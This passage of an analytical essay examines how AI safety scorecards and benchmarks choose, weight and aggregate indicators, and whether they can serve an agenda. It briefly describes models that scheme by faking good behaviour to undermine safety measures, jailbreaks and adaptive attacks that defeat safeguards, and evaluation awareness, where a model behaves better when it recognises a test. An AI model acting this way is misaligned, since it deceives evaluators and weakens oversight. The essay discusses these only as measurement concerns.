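# AI safety scorecards: how their indicators are chosen and weighted, and whether they can serve an agenda

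## What AI safety scorecards are and what it means for one to serve an agenda

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of scores that compares AI developers or AI systems on matters its publisher considers relevant to safety. Universities, nonprofits and private individuals have issued such scorecards since at least 2023. They mostly grade the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and a changing group of others. The public usually sees one letter or percentage per company. To produce it, someone has to decide what to look at, what counts as good and how much each item should matter. Many of the people who make those decisions also want AI companies to behave differently, so it is fair to ask whether their grades measure safety or promote a cause.

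### From one indicator to an overall grade

An indicator is one observable item on which a publisher scores a developer or a system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators. One, Whistleblowing Policy Transparency, covers how complete and public a company's system for internal warnings is, including which channels staff can use, what protection they get, and whether the company discloses outcomes. An outsider can check most of this. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy.

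A domain is a named group of indicators with its own grade. Whistleblowing Policy Transparency belongs to the domain Governance & Accountability, along with indicators on the company's legal structure, the quality of its whistleblowing policy, and how it has treated people who spoke up. The construct is what the publisher wants the domain to measure, which here is roughly whether a company's rules and culture let safety concerns prevail over profit. A company can do well on an indicator without doing well on the construct. Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks for quality, but FLI's reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company.

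An index is a scorecard that ends in one overall figure. Aggregation is the rule that turns many scores into one, and an indicator's weight is its share of the overall score. Within each domain, FLI leaves the weighting to seven outside reviewers, who each read the evidence, decide what matters most, and give each company one letter grade for every domain they cover. FLI then averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score and averages the six domain scores into an overall score, using the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

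Averaging the six domain scores sets some weights that nobody wrote down. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a reviewer who weights the four governance indicators equally gives Whistleblowing Policy Transparency 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 of the overall score, or about 4.2%. Information Sharing has ten indicators, so the same reviewer would give each of those 1/60, or about 1.7%. The difference comes entirely from how FLI grouped the indicators.

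### Grading companies and grading systems

FLI grades companies. Other scorecards rank models by their results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts or tasks. Stanford's HELM Safety, for example, tests how well language models resist harmful behaviour. A model can be easier to misuse, or test better, than its company's care and published policies would suggest. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that FLI's scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in production, and that they help more with judging a vendor's governance than with choosing a product.

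The two kinds overlap, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses benchmark results from four outside sources, including HELM Safety, as indicators in its Current Harms domain. This affected Alibaba Cloud's grades. FLI reports that reviewers found the company's benchmark performance stronger than expected, and it got a C- for Current Harms. It failed both Risk Assessment and Existential Safety, FLI's term for preparedness against AI systems that could escape human control or cause human extinction.

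### The main instruments

FLI, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issues its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The fourth edition (July 2026) covers nine companies and gives each a letter grade and a grade-point score. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66) and Mistral last with an F (0.33).

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which covers only what companies disclose about their foundation models and their own practices. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build other products. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the December 2025 edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the mean was 41.

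SaferAI, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes as a France-based nonprofit, grades companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that explain how they identify and limit severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' frameworks and gave scores from 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere). They took each framework at face value, and they acknowledge that a company may not follow its own. For example, they note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026.

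AI Lab Watch (2025) is the project of one man, Zach Stein-Perlman, who says on the site that he worries about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe. He graded seven companies in seven categories of criteria and published a weight for each category, from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. In July 2025 Anthropic had the highest score, 27%, and DeepSeek the lowest, 1%. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and regarded the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then showed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are now more than a year old.

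An early scorecard came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. On 27 October 2023, just before its AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for developers of advanced AI, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the two sets of documents in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Their group of 15 gave each company 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for a practice it "maybe" met and 0 for one it did not meet, then expressed the total as a percentage of the possible 84 points. On the group's own letter scale, Anthropic earned a B (82%), Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each) and OpenAI (74%) earned Cs, Amazon earned an E (58%) and Meta earned an F (48%).

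The group summed this up as no company meeting more than 82% of the practices, but the scores don't quite measure that. Under the same rule, a company that "maybe" met all 42 practices would score 50% without clearly meeting any. The scores also depended on how well a company had written its policy. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, apparently because it took a question about training data to be about user data.

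### Four senses of serving an agenda

The charge that a scorecard serves an agenda can mean four different things, and they are not equally serious.

In the mildest sense, a scorecard serves an agenda if its publisher wants to change what companies do. All these publishers say they do. Stanford CRFM says it measures transparency in order to increase it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped to encourage a "race to the top". The web edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". A publisher would probably struggle to avoid having this aim, since few people would spend months grading companies if they wanted nobody to act on the grades. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grading may lead companies to make strong promises mainly for the sake of their reputation, which would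 raise their scores without changing their practices. But a reader who knows the publisher's aim can allow for that.

A scorecard can also serve an agenda when its choice of indicators reflects values that reasonable people dispute. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) devotes one of its six domains to existential safety. It notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential safety, and defends including it by pointing to AI researchers who consider planning for it urgent. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or who cares more about fraud, surveillance or the self-harm cases now before the courts, would divide up the grade differently. Another FLI indicator records whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific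 consensus that it can be safe and controllable. A company that supports strict testing but rejects a prohibition would get no credit on this indicator.

SaferAI's results raise a similar dispute. Cohere's framework sets aside the risk of AI systems acting and replicating on their own, on the ground that research into it is still immature. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 10% or less for explaining which risks it left out, and the company finished last overall. A sceptic could read this as a penalty for disagreeing. SaferAI could reply that it took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a company has to justify in some detail why it ignores a hazard. Both positions are arguable, and any set of indicators would reflect a value judgment. A scorecard that left out loss of control, for example, would imply that loss of control doesn't matter much.

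An agenda can also be an interest, where the publisher, its funders or a company it favours stands to gain from the result. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company that it then graded, and G42 came third of twelve with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The connection, which Stelling and colleagues disclose in their footnotes, does not prove bias. G42 may have scored well without anyone inflating a score, either because its advisers knew what a good framework contains or because they had in mind the same template that SaferAI later graded against. SaferAI also published its quotations and reasoning for all 780 pairings of company and criterion, so readers can regrade G42 from the evidence.

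FLI also has interests, though less commercial ones. One of its indicators gives credit to companies that answer FLI's own survey, which helps FLI gather material for the index. Low grades also suit FLI, whose chair, Max Tegmark, argued in the release for the July edition that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Such interests are a reason to examine the scores more closely, but they are not evidence that the scores are wrong.

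The remaining way a scorecard can serve an agenda is for someone to alter its results to reach a conclusion they wanted in advance, and a small change can be enough. In FLI's July edition, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. Suppose an employee wanted Alibaba Cloud in fifth place and changed one reviewer's grade for it in one domain from a D to a C, which adds one point to that grade. Even if all seven reviewers had graded the domain, Alibaba Cloud's overall score would rise by 1/(7 × 6), or about 0.024, enough to move it ahead of Z.ai. Nobody outside FLI could see the change, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

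Altering the results is misconduct in a way that the other three are not, because it makes the published method false. A reader who dislikes the Future of Life Institute's interest in extinction, or distrusts SaferAI's tie to G42, still has a true account of how the grades were produced and can discount them accordingly. Intent also matters, since honest publishers make mistakes. The institute prints OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table of results and as a C+ in the paragraph above it, which looks like a proofreading error.

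### The order in which a scorecard maker decides

FLI divides its work into four steps: selecting indicators, selecting companies, collecting evidence and grading. The whole job is somewhat longer, and an agenda in any of the four senses has to enter at one of these points:

1. The publisher settles the construct and picks indicators for it. SaferAI started from a risk-management scheme and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group from a government list.
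2. The publisher chooses whom to grade. FLI used a public leaderboard of model capability, required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and kept DeepSeek for one more edition although its models had dropped out of the top ten.
3. Researchers collect evidence, partly from the companies themselves. Five of the nine companies answered FLI's 2026 survey. Only 30% of the companies that Stanford CRFM contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% the year before.
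4. Graders turn the evidence into scores, on a scale that may have three levels, as in the Leverhulme exercise, or seven, as at SaferAI.
5. The publisher weights the scores and adds them up, or leaves the weighting to reviewers.
6. Somebody tests whether the ranking survives other defensible choices, a check known as sensitivity analysis. The Leverhulme group put its spreadsheet online so that readers could enter different scores and watch the totals change.
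7. The publisher releases the grades, hears from the companies and revises the indicators for the next edition. FMTI's team did so for the first time in 2025, raising the bar on several indicators, and the mean score fell by 17 points.

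## Choosing indicators for companies

Nobody can directly observe how transparent a company is or how ready it is for a disaster, so scorecard makers have to rely on questions that an outsider can answer, usually from documents. The questions in the main scorecards come from quite different sources: research papers, the practices of other dangerous industries, promises the companies had made, one person's view of how AI could go wrong, and a mixture of laws, codes and expert concerns. The choice of source largely determines what a company can lose points for.

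### Research papers and the supply chain

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes how the FMTI team drew its original 100 indicators from published research on AI transparency, including work on data labour, computing, model evaluation and privacy. The team arranged them along the supply chain of a foundation model, with 32 on what goes into a model, 33 on the model itself, and 35 on its release and use. For 2025, the team rewrote many indicators but kept the three stages, and asked its advisory board and other AI researchers to review the new list.

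Working through the supply chain mainly helps a scorecard's maker avoid leaving things out. For example, FMTI has an indicator for the instructions a company gave to the people it hired to produce training data, which someone who thought only about the finished model would probably miss.

Each FMTI indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on which practices would satisfy it, and an example of a good enough answer. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes an indicator on web crawlers, the programs that collect pages from websites. To earn the point, a company must disclose its crawler's name and how website owners can opt out, including whether and how it respects robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not access. OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, and said that owners can use robots.txt or block the crawler's published addresses.

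Two graders would rarely disagree about whether a company has disclosed how it treats robots.txt. But a company that openly said it ignores robots.txt would presumably earn the point too, because the indicator covers disclosure and not conduct. That is fine in a transparency index, as long as nobody reads the total score as a measure of how well a company behaves.

### Risk management in other industries

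SaferAI bases its indicators on what a well-run company in a dangerous industry should do. In SaferAI's paper, Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a 2025 scheme by Campos and colleagues that adapted practices from aviation and nuclear power to AI. Siméon Campos also co-wrote the SaferAI paper, so the scorecard relies on SaferAI's own adaptation of those practices.

One principle in that scheme is that a company should decide how much risk it will accept before it measures any. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that never states its risk tolerance still sets one through the precautions it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it. They add that once the tolerance is written down, outsiders can see whether the company later relaxes it.

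To make the principle scorable, SaferAI split it into three criteria of rising difficulty. The same three appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), with these scores for five companies:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a tolerance, at least in words | 25% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Attaches a probability to at least a described scenario | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
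| Gives both severity and probability as numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

xAI did best because it had written the most explicit tolerance. The criteria do not ask whether the tolerance is low enough, so a company could accept a 10% yearly chance of a thousand deaths and still satisfy their wording. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this about their whole list: they check that a framework describes a process, and they can't tell whether the process is any good. A company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having thresholds.

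In the later assessment, every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. By then the criterion required a tolerance for "all" risks instead of "most", and xAI had replaced its draft framework with a final one that dropped some specific thresholds. Either change could have lowered xAI's score.

The comparison with aviation may also be unfair. Airlines and reactor operators developed their practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues call their list aspirational and argue that AI companies need to plan further ahead, because some AI accidents might leave no chance to learn. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk standards for AI predate general-purpose models, that scientists have reached little stable consensus, and that emerging AI safety practices sometimes conflict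 with established risk management. Three of them work at SaferAI, and two of those three also co-wrote the scorecard.

A low score may therefore mean that a company neglects a known practice, or that nobody yet knows how to carry it out. SaferAI's results suggest which explanation is more likely in different areas. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion would score 75% on risk governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation. Rules about audits and boards carry over from other industries fairly easily, but methods for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe do not.

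### Promises the companies made

Scoring companies on their own promises greatly weakens the objection that they never agreed to the scorecard's standard. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the original text. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

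OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%) and Apple satisfied four (13.3%), with a mean of 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them (92.2% on average) and worst on protecting their model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model.

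The paper gives the average score for weight security as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies with 0% but the table of scores lists at 100%. Changing that entry from 0% to 100% raises the average of the 16 companies from 16.7% to 22.9%, and Palantir's overall score by ten points.

Indicators can leave out much of what companies promised. In one sentence of the seventh commitment, companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, protect children, and work to manage AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues made four indicators from this sentence, but none for the promise to manage risks. A company earned the point for protecting children if it took steps to do so, and 11 of the 16 companies earned it. Adobe did so by scanning for known images of child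 sexual abuse, and Meta by working with two organisations that fight child exploitation.

Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms also prevents the detection of child exploitation there. They still gave Meta the point because the White House had not said what would count as enough, and they had decided to credit any constructive step even if the company also acted against it. The score therefore doesn't reflect how much a company does, or whether it also undermines that work. The point may not even concern AI, because the commitment doesn't make clear whether companies were promising to scan their platforms for known images or to stop their models from producing new ones.

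The scorers were stricter elsewhere. Meta claimed that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the scorers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but received no credit because it did not say that the bounty covers its AI systems. These readings are reasonable, but the scorers had to choose them, so even a list copied from the companies' own promises involves a good deal of its makers' judgment.

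Some of the promises also did not apply to every company. Anthropic makes no models that produce sound or images, so it received by default all four points for marking such content. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80% (24 of 30) to 77% (20 of 26). The effect is larger for companies with lower scores. A company with 11 points, including the same four by default, would fall from 37% to 27%.

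### A threat model, or a mixture

Zach Stein-Perlman chose the indicators for AI Lab Watch by starting from the dangers he fears. He worries, for example, that more capable models will sometimes scheme, which means faking good behaviour and undermining safety measures to gain power. From this he derives what companies should do, such as preparing to catch some scheming models and to deploy potentially scheming models safely. This approach lets him include matters that no law or promise covers, such as whether a company has a plan in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard.

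The list only makes sense to readers who share the worry, though, and a worry is often hard to turn into a precise question. Stein-Perlman says some of the actions recommended in his separate list, *What AI companies should do*, amount to doing good things in some area without specifying what those things are. The scheming category also hardly distinguishes the companies. Google DeepMind got 8%, Anthropic 3%, and the other five 2% each.

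The Future of Life Institute says its domains echo the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary reporting scheme. The existential safety domain comes from expert concern instead, and the Safety Frameworks domain takes its structure from SaferAI. For 2026, the institute kept 35 indicators and added two, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use of AI. It also gave reviewers a guide to the relevant American state laws and the EU code, as background, not as a marking scheme.

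Because the index draws on so many sources, it can still cover a topic that one law or promise omits. But FLI has no single principle for deciding what to leave out. SaferAI can reject an indicator because it isn't part of risk management, and Wang and colleagues can reject one because no company promised it. FLI can include almost anything experts care about, which gives it more room to add indicators that reflect its own positions.

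### Deciding which indicators to keep

Wherever the candidate indicators come from, the scorecard's maker has to narrow them down. An indicator is worth keeping if it is relevant to what the scorecard is meant to measure, has evidence available for every company, shows differences between companies, doesn't repeat another indicator, and covers something a company can act on. Few indicators do well on all five criteria.

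Whether an indicator is relevant depends on what the scorecard is meant to measure. In the White House exercise, Adobe earned a point for a plan to teach 30 million people AI literacy, content creation and digital marketing. The companies had promised to support education, so the point belongs in a study of whether they kept their promises, but it would only add noise to a safety scorecard.

SaferAI narrowed its scope because it needed evidence on every company. Its 2024 ratings used any public document, including research papers and reports on individual models. Stelling and colleagues now read only the safety frameworks, partly because large companies publish far more and could earn points through volume alone. The researchers also could not tell whether companies still followed practices described in old papers. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attacking a model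 to find unforeseen faults) in 2022, but that may have been a single experiment. The narrower scope makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes work that a company does and leaves out of its framework.

An indicator cannot change the ranking if every company gets the same score on it. In the White House exercise, all 16 companies got credit for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway, and for joining an information-sharing forum, since they all belonged to the same government consortium. These two indicators raise every score by 6.7 points. None of the companies got credit for helping citizens understand AI. One of AI Lab Watch's designers, commenting on Stein-Perlman's announcement, said that the places most worth a reader's attention are usually those where scores vary most or are especially high or low.

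A scorecard's maker might still keep a question that every company fails, because a regulator may want to know what the whole industry lacks. For example, the companies SaferAI rated scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to look for previously unknown kinds of risk. A maker who only wanted to rank the companies would drop this question because it doesn't help separate them.

Duplicates are harder to spot, because two indicators with different names can rest on the same fact. Amazon and Anthropic each earned two points for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Wang and colleagues highlight that Forum members averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%. If every member got both points this way, membership would account for up to 2/30, or 6.7 percentage points, of a lead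 of about 34. Most of the gap would remain, but part of it comes from how the researchers built the list.

Companies can't always act on an indicator. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which a company can't sign alone. Wang and colleagues also found it odd to ask for better protection of model weights from companies that mostly do not develop models. SaferAI handles this better, since it suggests a specific improvement for every company on every criterion. But the easiest improvements are often things like adding a sentence to a policy or signing a pledge, and a list of indicators based on those would mostly reward good drafting.

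### Policies, practice and outcomes

An indicator can measure what a company says it will do, what it does, or what happens as a result. SaferAI scores only what companies say they will do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) covers all three in different domains. Its Safety Frameworks domain grades published policies, Risk Assessment covers the tests a company has run on its current models, and Current Harms covers what FLI calls "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes".

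People who study industrial accidents call the measures a company takes to prevent harm processes, and the harm that does or doesn't occur outcomes. An accident at an oil refinery shows the difficulty of judging safety by outcomes, even though they seem like the better thing to measure because nobody wants good procedures for their own sake.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP had relied heavily on the site's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded in 2007 that this rate had not given a true picture of how well the site controlled the hazards of refining. Injury rates mostly reflect frequent, small accidents such as falls.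 They are a poor guide to hazards such as worn equipment, faulty instruments and broken alarms, which may hurt nobody for years and then kill many people at once.

BP's figures accurately measured the outcome of one kind of danger, but managers used them to judge another. People who design AI scorecards can make the same mistake if they treat a model's good record on everyday harms, or good results on safety benchmarks, as evidence that the company could contain a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon. Every company has the same perfect record on a catastrophe that has never happened, so an outcome indicator couldn't distinguish between companies until one occurred.

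Process indicators can mislead too, since a refinery can have an excellent maintenance manual but broken alarms. After Texas City, the oil industry adopted indicators that fall between process and outcome measures. Under a 2010 American Petroleum Institute standard, companies count leaks of hazardous material and the times a safety system was activated. These events are frequent enough to count and have the same causes as an explosion. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be a count of near misses, such as how often a model got past a safeguard during testing. FLI looks at whether companies report serious incidents, but comparing near misses across all nine companies would require them to record near misses in the same way and publish them.

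FLI's outcome indicators are incomplete even for harms that have already happened. One of its reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". FLI agrees that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm, because effects such as psychosis linked to chatbots, weakened independent thinking and concentration of power are hard to count or trace to one company.

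### What public evidence leaves out

Requiring public evidence rules out some important subjects from the start. The clearest case is the security of model weights. Someone who stole a company's weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, so a careful developer should guard them closely and avoid revealing to potential thieves exactly how it does so.

FLI admits that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and says it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. These are different subjects, since a company might test thoroughly whether its model can break into other people's computers and still defend its own computers poorly.

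The other scorecards deal with the gap differently. AI Lab Watch has a category for protecting weights and code against the most capable attackers, and no company scores above 5% in it. SaferAI grades the security measures that a company promises in its framework. Wang and colleagues gave points for public evidence of security and zero where they found none, although they acknowledge that a company may have good reasons not to publish any. The companies had not promised to publish anything under seven of the eight commitments, including the one on weights. A zero on weight security therefore means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, not that the weights are easy to steal.

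Whether a company earned a point could depend on how its policy was worded. Under the White House text, a company should have a "robust" programme to detect insider threats, as strong as the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets. Anthropic earned that point because its policy indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. It missed the next point, on limiting access to the weights, because the same policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that they limited access to the weights. An extra sentence might have earned that point without any change in who had access.

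Companies could probably disclose more about their security without helping a thief. Wang and colleagues observe that at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators, which suggests that some disclosure is safe. Stelling and colleagues think more disclosure would not be enough, because a company with strong practices but little documentation can score below one with weak practices and detailed documentation. They think outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits.

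## Using benchmark results as indicators for AI systems

Outsiders can test a model without relying on what its developer writes about it. They send it a set of prompts, judge the answers and report the share that passes, which can serve as an indicator in a scorecard. Someone has to decide which hazards to test, which prompts to send, who judges the answers and what counts as a pass. The result still looks more objective than a reading of company policies, because testers can put the same prompts to every model.

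Developers who choose their own safety tests can pick the ones that make their models look good. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. In response, Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five tests on 24 models.

### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes academics and representatives of small and large companies. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, along with universities and nonprofits, among the organisations whose staff have worked on the benchmark. Some companies that receive grades have therefore helped write the test.

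Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe 12 hazard categories in three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards, which matter only in some settings: sexual content and specialised advice.

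Each category has its own rule for what counts as a violation. In the specialised advice category, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, an answer passes if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is right. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine and still pass by adding that the user should consult a doctor. Almost anyone can spot a disclaimer without the expertise needed to judge the advice's accuracy.

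MLCommons hired three suppliers to write most of the prompts for its benchmark. It has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and keeps another 12,000 secret for official grading, so that nobody can train a model on them. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some are written as if by a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others as if by a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None are written as if by an expert who keeps adapting an attack until it works.

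Several AI models judge the answers together. MLCommons trained some of them on examples labelled by a majority vote of three people. It doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise filter its chatbot's answers with the same judges and get a perfect score even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the judges.

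MLCommons bases a system's grade on the percentage of its answers that violate the rules, divided by a reference percentage. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores.

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
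| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose the two small models violate the rules in 2% and 4% of their answers. The reference rate is then 4%, and a chatbot that violates them in 1.9% of its answers earns Very Good. If better small models later lower the reference rate to 1%, the same chatbot would earn Fair for the same answers. Ghosh and colleagues want the standard to rise in this way, but only Excellent has a fixed threshold, so readers can't compare the other grades from different years without knowing the reference rate for each.

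The overall grade also treats all violations alike. A chatbot that failed 200 of the 1,000 prompts on child sexual exploitation and no others would have an overall violation rate of 200/12,000, or 1.7%. With a reference rate of 4%, it would be graded Very Good. A chatbot whose only failures were 200 missing disclaimers on financial advice would get the same grade. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, which is a better starting point for a reader who cares about one hazard.

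Errors by the judges make the grades less certain. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this affects grades much less than it seems to, because the judges make the same mistakes about the reference system. However, the mistakes don't cancel out completely. Suppose the judges catch every violation but also flag 3% of safe answers. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 4%, and a reference with a true rate of 2% would have a measured rate of about 4.9%. The ratio of the two rates would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, lowering the chatbot's grade from Very Good to Good. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

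In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 1.0 as the current safety benchmark, with results in English and French. Its published grades for named systems include several for models from 2024, such as a Very Good for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Good for GPT-4o. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met the conditions for inclusion but do not appear because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. NVIDIA employed the first-named author of the AILuminate paper. A company that expects a poor grade has a reason to opt out, so the published grades may make the industry look safer than it is.

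### Determined users and recognisable tests

MLCommons warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't show that a model is safe. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* suggests how much a good result can miss. It compares the grades of 39 unnamed systems before and after jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Under attack, 35 of the systems got a lower grade, and five of those fell from Good to Poor.

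Even a chatbot graded Good in that exercise could violate the rules in up to 23.1% of its answers, a limit that implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. Some of those violations may be false alarms, since MLCommons considers the judges' error rates too high for important decisions. MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in early 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

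A fixed list of attacks also can't represent an attacker who learns from each failure. In a small study that Ghosh and colleagues report, the company PRISM Eval let a program revise its attacks, and the attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Attacks that worked on one model often failed on another.

A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. AILuminate's prompts could be easy to recognise because experts wrote them to be clear-cut, while real users are often less clear about their intentions. Suppose two models would each give violating answers to 10% of real requests, but one recognises 60% of the test prompts and answers all of those safely. That model's measured rate would be 4%, and if the other model were the reference, its grade would be Very Good instead of Good. Some developers have outsiders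 test for this ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The Future of Life Institute records that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, checked Meta's Muse Spark for it.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) approaches such problems by grading the benchmarks themselves. Its project, BenchRisk, began with a list of faults that the makers of AILuminate's predecessor had found in their own work and that could give people a false sense of safety. It includes faults that nobody yet knows how to fix.

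### The Center for AI Safety's dashboard

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, averages several tests instead of running one large one. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that ranks leading models separately on text, vision and risk. CAIS runs the tests itself, so developers can't choose favourable conditions. Its Risk Index is the average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

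- Agent Red Teaming measures how often attackers can make an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, misbehave.
- The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model refuses hazardous expert questions about viruses.
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, measures here whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.
- MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure.
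- Machiavelli measures deception in text-based games.
- TextQuests measures needless harm in text-based adventure games.

These are different subjects, and a single one can change a model's rank. In the results that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 came third of eight with an average of 47.1 (lower is better). It owed much of this to the virology test, where it scored 43.9 and most of its rivals scored above 98. The institute describes this test as measuring refusals, but since lower scores are better, the figures must be the share of questions a model did not refuse. If Grok had scored 99.5 on it, as Google DeepMind's Gemini did, its average would have been 56.3 and it would have come fifth.

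Missing results can also change a model's rank. Alibaba Cloud's model had no score for Agent Red Teaming, so its average of 56.3 covers only five tests. The other seven models averaged about 72 on that test. If Alibaba Cloud's model had scored the same, its average would have been 58.9 and it would have ranked behind Gemini.

### Whether a safety score is only a capability score

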